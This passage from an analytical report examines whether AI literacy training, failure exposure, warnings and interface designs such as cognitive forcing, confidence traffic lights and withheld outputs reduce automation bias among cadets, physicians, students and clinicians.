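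In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and this source was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. Whatever the description, the researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right, so it was right about half the time. Because there were only two possible answers, the suggestions were no more accurate than a coin toss, but nothing in the descriptions indicated this.

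Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background. Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the score. Familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, and experience, such as programming or using AI applications, made up two-fifths each. Only 25 people got full marks on the quiz, so the score mostly reflects exposure to AI and is a poor measure of whether someone understands how these systems fail.

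The researchers expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They predicted that people with no AI background would distrust the algorithm, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would come closer to calibrated reliance. The estimated chance that someone changed her answer after AI advice did rise and then fall as AI background increased.

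| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Combined score** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The percentage alone can't show whether someone who changes 16% of her answers is ignoring bad advice or good advice. The curve therefore describes how readily people change their answers, and is weaker evidence about errors than the phrase "automation bias" suggests.

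The low figure at the right-hand end is also partly an extrapolation. In the researchers' statistical model, a combined score of *x* changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

compared with a score of zero. This expression is largest at *x* = 0.42, where it gives the 25% in the table, and it gives 16% at *x* = 1. But the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86, and there the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background at all. The simple averages, without any model, also rise and fall, but they peak earlier, at a score of about 0.2.

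A smaller analysis in the study's appendix comes closer to measuring errors. It covers people who did badly in the practice rounds and includes only changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This is the survey's best evidence that people who know more about AI use its advice more selectively, although they may also have been more attentive or better at comparing shapes.

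Skill at the task had an effect similar in size to that of AI background. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. The most accurate people also paid more attention to the description of the algorithm. They switched about 20% of the time if it had been extensively tested and 16% if it had not, while the description made little difference to the least accurate people.

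### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a few bonus marks for finishing the survey. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

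| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| **AI background score (0 to 1)** | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **Right answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, model estimate for rounds where it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

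Both pairs of figures for wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The researchers got 3.9% and 9.0% by dividing the number of harmful switches by all the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. About half of those rounds had right advice, so they could not have produced this error. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are roughly twice as high because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The higher pair is the right one for an employer who wants to know what happens when an aid is wrong. In both pairs, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

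The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered little. The public's rates were 11.7% with extensive testing and 11.4% without. In this experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so attending to it did not help the cadets. The habit would be useful in a real command post, where a well-tested system should be more accurate.

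Kahn and colleagues take the last row of the table to mean that the cadets resisted wrong advice better but were no more willing to accept right advice. But the row probably includes rounds in which the AI confirmed a participant's first answer and left her nothing to reject. If half the rounds had right advice, then 44% or 45% of all rounds is about nine-tenths of the rounds with right advice. Cadets who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have disagreed with right advice that often. The similar percentages are therefore poor evidence that the two groups rejected right advice equally often.

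### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and that teaching is a plausible cause of the difference, but Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove it. Horowitz told the news site Defense One only that such training "could be effective", although the site ran the firmer headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

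West Point selects its students, so the comparison with the public was not randomized. The students also expect to use military systems in combat, which gives them a reason to take aircraft identification seriously. They were 72% male, against 43% of the public sample, and all attended one American institution, whereas the public came from nine countries. ChatGPT's release during the three years between the surveys further complicates the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little since 2022, but they have no 2025 public sample to confirm this.

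The practice scores suggest another explanation, which is that many members of the public could barely do the task. They averaged 52%, and guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer her own answer to that of an algorithm that has supposedly been extensively tested. Her switching would not count as bias by Moray and Inagaki's standard, under which behaviour is biased only if it departs from the best available strategy.

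The formula gives a rough idea of how much skill could matter, if the practice scores are a fair guide to *u*. They may not be, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden. The model's estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% correspond to *u* × *m*, the share of wrong suggestions that misled someone who would otherwise have been right.

| | Right alone (*u*) | Changes her mind (*m*) | Catch rate |
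|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched public** | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| **Public with the cadets' resistance** | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| **Public with the cadets' skill** | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **West Point cadets** | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

On these assumptions, the cadets caught twice as many of the AI's errors as the public did, and their skill at identifying aircraft contributed at least as much to this difference as their resistance to advice. A course on AI could explain only the resistance, and perhaps only part of it, because people who know an answer are usually harder to talk out of it.

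Kahn and colleagues can reasonably reply that they adjusted for practice scores and still found a clear gap between the groups, but the adjustment may miss much of the effect of skill. Like the invented expert, a more skilled person has more right answers to lose but is harder to sway. The two effects can cancel out in a measure like this one, so the lack of a significant relationship with practice scores doesn't show that skill is unimportant.

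Once the same model includes which group a person belongs to, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI have a significant effect on how often people follow wrong advice. This is discouraging evidence about AI literacy, because if knowledge of AI explained the cadets' advantage, people with higher AI background scores should have followed wrong advice less often than others in their own group.

That result is also limited, because the model uses only 870 rounds and fits a straight-line relationship, which could miss one that rises and then falls. But the earlier curve doesn't clearly favour the cadets either. Kahn and colleagues place them further along it, towards calibrated reliance, yet their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the 2022 formula peaks. The comparison is approximate because the 2026 study weights the parts of the score differently and counts science and engineering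 degrees.

West Point could easily run a better test by giving its AI teaching to a randomly chosen half of a class before the experiment and the same teaching to the other half afterwards. Apart from chance differences, the two halves would then differ only in what they had learned.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan who had already been trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from the summer of 2025, the training lasted 20 hours and covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

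The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six for the other half. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

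Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference in the accuracy of their leading diagnoses was larger, at 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. It may have been larger for physicians who read the recommendations, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but should have been "identifiable by trained doctors", so medical knowledge should have been enough to catch them.

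The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. The same researchers have since run a trial of behavioural nudges, again with only AI-trained physicians.

The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. The physicians shown planted errors both received wrong advice and missed the right advice that the others got, and only the effect of the wrong advice is harm done by the AI. The same problem affects any study that compares good advice with bad advice but has no group without advice.

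The companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. It gave 58 AI-trained physicians up to six cases, again with a limit of 75 minutes. Physicians who could use a language model alongside conventional resources scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

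Together, the two trials suggest that correct advice greatly helps these physicians. In the first trial, a loss of 28 points per flawed case implies a score of about 57% on those cases, higher than the 42.6% that physicians without AI scored in the second. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't show that flawed advice was better than none. But the 14-point gap can't be read as the harm done by wrong advice, because some of it may reflect the loss of correct advice.

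The language model working alone scored on average 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have overridden right answers, never asked for them, or written less complete reports than the graders wanted. AI literacy training did not enable these physicians to get the most out of the model, or those in the other trial to catch all its errors.

In the earlier trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model raised physicians' scores by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, according to MedPath's *LLMs Show Limited Benefit in Enhancing Physician Diagnostic Reasoning*, so physicians with access closed an eighth of the gap. The trained physicians in Pakistan closed about 70% of theirs, 27.5 points out of 39.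 Training may explain part of the difference, but the trials used different physicians who started from different levels. Even if training explained all of it, the comparison would show that trained physicians accept more correct advice, which is useful, but not that they catch more errors.

### A wrong colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating results like these as evidence of a special susceptibility to bad advice from AI. Wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians too. The right response to advice depends on how accurate the physician and the adviser each are and whether they make their errors on different cases.

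The evidence supports the first half of the objection. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's wider survey, people were most likely to change their answers when advised by a human analyst with extensive testing and training. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists followed bad advice equally often whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. If people defer to plausible advice in general, a course about the peculiarities of AI may address only a small part of the problem.

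An example shows why the second half matters. Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. Two supervisors would each be right on 800 without it, but they would make their mistakes on different cases.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when the aid is wrong (100 cases)** | 90 | 10 |
| **Wrong when the aid is right (900 cases)** | 190 | 110 |
| **Total right without the aid** | 800 | 800 |
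| **Cases where she or the aid is right** | 990 | 910 |

Both supervisors should usually defer to the aid, because it is more accurate than they are. If either always used her own answer, her score would fall from 900 to 800. But A could in principle add 90 right decisions to the aid's 900, while B could add only 10. Testing their overall accuracy without the aid would not show this difference.

To add those 90, A has to know when she is right and the aid is wrong. She disagrees with it 280 times and is right in 90 of those cases. Being told in a lecture that AI makes mistakes might persuade her to trust herself more often, but on average that would make her decisions worse. It would help her to know where this aid tends to fail, or which cases she judges well. General AI literacy teaches little about either, except where a type of system has a characteristic fault, such as the tendency of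 language models to invent references.

The comparison with colleagues is limited because one aid may advise every supervisor in an organisation, so a single flaw can mislead all of them at once. A mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask her. Employers therefore have a stronger reason to prepare people for an aid's errors than for a colleague's, even if the psychology is the same.

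### Trained and untrained users

In an experiment conducted before chatbots were widespread, knowledge of machine learning did not protect people from a decision aid's errors. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning. Participants followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. They failed to use what they knew when they made their decisions, and a course that only adds knowledge may not fix that.

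Training one group and leaving another untrained is a more reliable test than comparing people who already differ in expertise. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) came close to this design. In it, 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, while a control group of 133 did a different activity. The trained group reported higher AI literacy afterwards, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the trained and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the controls, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. So people can gain AI literacy without becoming noticeably more wary than those who have only heard about the limitations. Neither outcome measures whether a person would catch a wrong answer.

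Results from schools are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It also recommends that researchers measure what students do as well as what they say about themselves. It cites a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, whose title reports that a short AI literacy intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". The findings are compatible, because a student can learn to write better prompts and ask more questions but still be unable to tell when a reply is wrong.

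Knowledge of the rules for using AI may be more closely linked to behaviour at work. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a survey of nurses at one Romanian hospital, found that nurses who knew more about AI law were much more likely to use the hospital's early-warning system as its procedures required. Nurses with previous governance training were also more likely to do so, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for legal literacy. A survey at one point in time can't establish whether the knowledge changed the nurses' behaviour or whether conscientious nurses learned the rules. Nurses who follow the procedures may also still miss the system's errors.

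Medical students have had similar difficulty judging AI's influence on their own reasoning. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students an exercise that began with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, with the largest gains among those who started out least accurate. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, but they did not reliably recognize whether it had helped or harmed them. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, the results don't show what it contributed.

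## Which training and support help supervisors catch errors?

Hayden and colleagues recommend that medical students' practice with AI include a debriefing led by teachers. This makes sense because people rarely learn from practice alone which of an aid's outputs were wrong. The bank analyst could work through a thousand payments in training and learn nothing about the program's errors if nobody told her which recommendations were mistaken. Seeing errors and learning that they were errors seems to matter more than how long the training lasts.

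### More practice with a working aid

Longer practice is the easiest thing to add to a course. In a flight simulation much like the one from 1993, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice, then either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. People became more complacent when reliability was high and constant, and they also came to find the work less demanding. An extra half-hour of training with consistently reliable automation therefore gives trainees more time in the conditions that encourage complacency.

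*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), reports a more direct test of the effect of good experience. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on, and an aid diagnosed the fault. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

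Half the students saw the aid give five correct diagnoses before a false one, and the other half saw 20. Six of the 44 students in the shorter condition missed the error, as did five of the 44 in the longer one. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no measurable difference to how many students caught the error, although those who had never seen the aid fail trusted it increasingly over the first hour and a half.

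### Warnings and explanations

A trainer can also tell people that the aid makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared three ways of saying so. In it, 144 students, working alone or in pairs, flew four short simulated flights on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button at certain points on a map and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. An aid announced these events and recommended which button to press. Over the four flights, it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The map and gauges were always right, and the experimenters told everyone so.

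All the students also heard that the aid was good but imperfect. Beyond that, their instructions differed.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| **You can check the aid against the map and gauges** | 3.84 |
| **You must check it** | 3.31 |
| **You must check it, and here are the two errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them** | 2.59 |

Students who heard the explanation followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either of the other groups. The order to check had no reliable effect without the explanation. The word "Verify", which appeared beside every directive for half the students, also had no reliable effect. Most directives were right, so a student who obeyed the order to check would usually have found no error, and people soon stop noticing a reminder attached to every message.

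None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because an event that the aid misses doesn't remind a supervisor of what the trainer said, as a wrong directive might. That is a guess, but it fits the other results on missed alarms. Even the students who heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong directives, although the same screen showed accurate gauges.

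Skitka also found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the co-pilots also had a reason to look away, because they were given multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Each member of a pair may also have left some of the watching to the other. An employer who adds a second signature to an approval form should not assume that the second signer has checked the decision.

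Another experiment in the same report suggests why warnings do so little. Students who worked with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students who did the same job without the aid missed 0.18. The task was well within the students' ability, and those with the aid knew that it was fallible, but they had largely stopped watching for themselves. Students still performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% without it.

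### Meeting the aid's failures

The most encouraging results come from failure exposure. In this training, people experience real or staged errors by the aid as well as being told that errors occur. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation with 24 engineering students, but excluded one for not following the procedure. Each student attended two four-hour sessions. In the first, they learned to find and manage faults by hand. The second began with an hour of practice with the aid, during which ten faults occurred.

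Everyone was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During the practice hour, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and failed to announce two of the ten faults for the other half. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked a fault the aid had missed would find out.

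The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid announced and correctly diagnosed most of them, but it did not announce the 10th and 13th, and it misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicks per minute on system data while the aid reported no fault** | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| **Overlooked the 10th fault (unannounced)** | 80% | 18% |
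| **Overlooked the 13th fault (unannounced)** | 22% | 18% |
| **Relevant data checked before accepting a diagnosis** | about 60% | about 60% |
| **Accepted the false diagnosis of the 14th fault** | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny, and the percentages for the 10th fault represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. A gap that wide is still unlikely to be chance. The improvement required about a third more looking.

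By the 13th fault, the students who had only received a warning were doing nearly as well as the others. One failure during the work had taught them about as much as two staged failures had taught the rest. Showing trainees failures may therefore teach them something they would learn anyway, but earlier, when mistakes do no harm. This is valuable if the first failure at work could kill someone, and even more valuable where supervisors seldom find out about failures, as at the bank.

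The exposure did not help students catch the false diagnosis. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault monitored the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. But when it did report one, they checked the diagnosis no more thoroughly than the other students, and about three-quarters of both groups accepted the false one. Bahner and colleagues recount that the same laboratory had earlier found the opposite pattern. Trainees who encountered false diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

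Bahner and colleagues see this as a good sign, because calibrated reliance requires people to judge an aid's functions separately, and evidently they can. Trainers therefore have to stage failures of every function. If the bank's program both flags payments and names the suspected type of fraud, trainees need to see frauds that it fails to flag and frauds that it names incorrectly. A course that covered only the missing flags might even do harm, since an analyst who has learned that the program misses frauds could conclude that whatever it does report must be right.

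It is unclear how far experience with one error prepares supervisors for others. The experiments distinguish alarms from diagnoses, but do not show whether someone who has seen an aid falsely diagnose a blocked valve is better prepared for a false diagnosis of a faulty sensor. A system that reads chest X-rays can fail in far more ways than a life-support aid with a handful of possible faults, and no trainer could stage every failure.

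### One early failure

Reichenbach and colleagues tested much less exposure to the aid's errors. Half of their 88 students saw one false diagnosis at the start of the session, while the other half saw only correct diagnoses until the final, false one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

The early failure also changed how people treated correct diagnoses. Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had experienced the failure looked at 97.4% of the data needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the rest, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and slowly recovered as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they kept checking nearly everything. This suggests that exposing trainees to failures can keep them checking even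 as their trust recovers.

However, almost all of the reduction in errors came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses before the final false one. In that group, 6 of 22 were fooled without the early failure and none with it. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of 22 were fooled without the early failure and 2 of 22 with it. The protection may have worn off over two hours, or the students who saw no early failure may have been lucky, but groups of 22 are too small to tell which.

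Nobody in either experiment reported how often trainees went on to reject correct diagnoses, so the cost in false overrides is unknown.

### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues found that looking at the data, which most training aims to make supervisors do, was often not enough to catch an error. The researchers stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, and asked what the aid had proposed, which data the student had looked at and what the data had shown. The students' answers and the computer's record of their clicks together show where each of the 11 failed checks went wrong.

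| What went wrong | Students |
|---|---|
| **Did not look at all the data needed to check the diagnosis** | 6 |
| **Looked at all of it but could not report correctly what it showed** | 4 |
| **Looked at all of it, reported it correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway** | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much too low and they had clicked on it seconds before. They had kept checking but no longer took in what they saw. The student in the last row could not give a clear reason for the decision. Among those who caught the error, a much smaller share could not recall the data (4 of 77).

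In the 2008 experiment, too, about one in five of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at everything needed to refute it. An employer who audits supervisors by logging which screens they open would have found no fault with any of these people. Checklists have the same weakness. These results suggest that a form asking the analyst to record the age of the account and the date of the last password change would be harder to complete absent-mindedly than one asking her to tick "history reviewed", but neither team tested this.

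Thorough checking on ordinary cases was associated with catching the error. In the 2008 study, the students who rejected the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant data on the nine earlier faults, when the aid was right, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

Nearly three-quarters of the students accepted the false diagnosis in the 2008 experiment, but only one in eight did in the 2010 experiment. The 2010 students checked more than 90% of the relevant data, even if they had never seen the aid fail. The simulation had changed between the experiments, and the 2010 students had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before they could take part. The experiments were not designed for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence, but it suggests that making sure people can do the job unaided may help more than any warning about the aid.

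### Can training prevent automation bias?

Training can reduce automation bias, but employers can't rely on it alone, because some people in the experiments went on following wrong advice after every kind of training. Skitka's explanation reduced the number of wrong directives that people followed by a third, and one early failure reduced the share of people who accepted a false diagnosis from 20% to under 5%. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, but too pessimistic if readers take it to mean that training makes no difference.

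A better reason for pessimism is that all these trainees were students, and the researchers tested them within hours of the training, on the same simulation. The results therefore don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a working ward or control room. The 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, which suggests that results from students at a simulator may not transfer. But the description of that course does not say that the physicians were given staged errors and then told which ones they had missed.

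### Teaching people where a model fails

Trainers can make a life-support aid fail one function at a time. With a machine-learning system, they first have to discover where it fails and then describe those failures in a way a supervisor can remember. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to do this with plain-language rules that specify when people can rely on an AI agent. At the bank, such a rule might read, "Don't rely on 'release' if the customer changed her phone number this week."

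The invented Supervisor A lacked this kind of knowledge. A reliable rule would let her overrule the aid where she is the better judge and defer to it elsewhere. How close real rules come to this depends on whether the model's errors fall into groups that people can describe. The rules would also go out of date whenever the supplier retrained the model. And if people's wariness is as specific as the Berlin experiments suggest, a supervisor with a list of the aid's weaknesses may check less everywhere else.

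Supervisors who use a language model can also ask it to defend its answer. This would be easy to teach, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, and Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had contributed. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange were significantly less likely to answer correctly. A replication showed the same pattern.

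People probably talk longer about the questions they find hardest, so the extra conversation may not have done any harm, but the data don't support the idea that interrogating the model helps. Recchia and colleagues think some of the improvement could have come from a simpler strategy, with people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If so, that part of the improvement came from task expertise, which will become less valuable as models can answer more of the questions their supervisors can.

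Having people look things up had a worse result. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and let them research the claims online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. People looking for evidence about a claim can easily end up looking for evidence that supports it, and training that only told them to "verify with other sources" would not prevent this.

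### Making people think first

Training helps only if the supervisor remembers it at the right moment. Designers can instead change what she sees or has to do when the aid's output arrives. Cognitive forcing designs make her think about the case before she can accept the aid's answer. In the simplest version, she gives her own answer before seeing the aid's. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology study deferred to the aid much less often when they worked this way.

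This method is slow because an analyst who must reach her own verdict on every payment does the whole job by hand. The program then improves her accuracy without saving her any work. The method also does little for a novice, whose own first answer may be no better than a guess.

Recchia and colleagues tested a form of forcing that does not require the person to know the answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers, and a model that answered 75% of them correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them had to read the model's arguments for both answers before they could converse with it.

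Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but brought no overall advantage. People may have become more willing to reject the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Or the overall benefit may have been hard to detect. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 10 points on those would add only 2.5 points to the total. Either way, an employer might accept this result if missing an error does far more harm than overriding a correct answer.

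The format of the aid's explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade article about research by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), reports that radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Separate steps may give an expert more places to notice a mistake than a familiar-looking list, which presents a conclusion with little to test.

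### Traffic lights

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with doctors of the confidence display that Wickens and colleagues recommended. The researchers randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to work with or without a set of cues. To be eligible, physicians needed at least ten hours of structured instruction in using a language model, according to the trial's registration. They assessed six written cases and could choose when to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

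Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Those who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

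The score averages all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three with planted errors, it was about 15 points per flawed case, roughly half of the 28 points by which planted errors seem to have lowered physicians' scores in the group's earlier trial. This comparison is only rough, because the trials used different physicians and different models. The later trial also can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The light seems the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and so can't help a physician decide which one to doubt.

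A more serious doubt is that researchers inserted the errors into otherwise sound recommendations, and the three other language models may be good at spotting errors of that kind. They may also make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes unprompted, since they learned from much of the same text. They would then rate a wrong answer highly, and the physician would see a green light on it, which would probably be worse than seeing no light. The value of the cues therefore depends on how often the models are wrong about the same cases. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors could measure this.

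### Withholding doubtful outputs

A designer can have the aid withhold its answer when that answer is likely to be wrong. Most evaluations of this idea have been simulations based on decisions that people made without an aid, on the assumption that people would decide the same way when an aid withheld its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states.

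The task was to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause alone or together. Each clinician assessed nine cases drawn from the records of 45 patients. They had no AI help with the first three. For the other six, an AI scored each of the three causes, and in half of those cases it was wrong about at least one. Some clinicians saw all the scores, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The results below cover only the causes whose scores the system withheld or would have withheld.

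| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Needed treatments that clinicians left out** | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave** | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. The assumption behind the simulations therefore fails for missed treatments, which Jabbour and colleagues note may do more harm in this illness than unneeded ones.

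Clinicians may have read the missing score as a weak "no". They may also have given more weight to the causes that did have scores because they could see them. Instruction had not solved the problem, even though clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. They also rated the cases as slightly harder than clinicians who saw every score did.

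Judged by accuracy alone, missing advice did less harm than wrong advice, as in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues. In their experiment, though, the whole aid stopped giving advice, which is less ambiguous than one blank box among several filled ones.

The test conditions were also more favorable than those in real use. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the system hid every wrong score and only a few right ones. A real aid has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it will show some wrong scores as if they were reliable. A supervisor who is used to the aid withholding doubtful scores may trust those errors even more.

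The effects differed between groups of clinicians, although Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance. Physicians' accuracy fell 10 points when they saw wrong scores and recovered only 2 of those points when the scores were withheld. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, lost 18 points and recovered 13. Clinicians who had used a decision aid in practice lost 9 points and recovered all of them, and their rate of missed treatments ended up only 2 points above the level without AI. Those who had never used one lost 12 points and recovered 3, and their rate of missed treatments ended up 13 points above the level without AI.

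The clinicians who had the experience were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Their recovery might be due to the experience, their age or some unrecorded difference, but probably not to being physicians, since physicians as a whole recovered very little. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could teach clinicians to keep considering a condition when the aid defers. The tick-box achieved little, and a few staged failures helped the engineering students a lot, so the training should probably include patients who have the condition that the aid left blank, and have an instructor tell the clinicians afterwards which of those patients they left untreated.

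## What do years of using an aid do to checking and skill?

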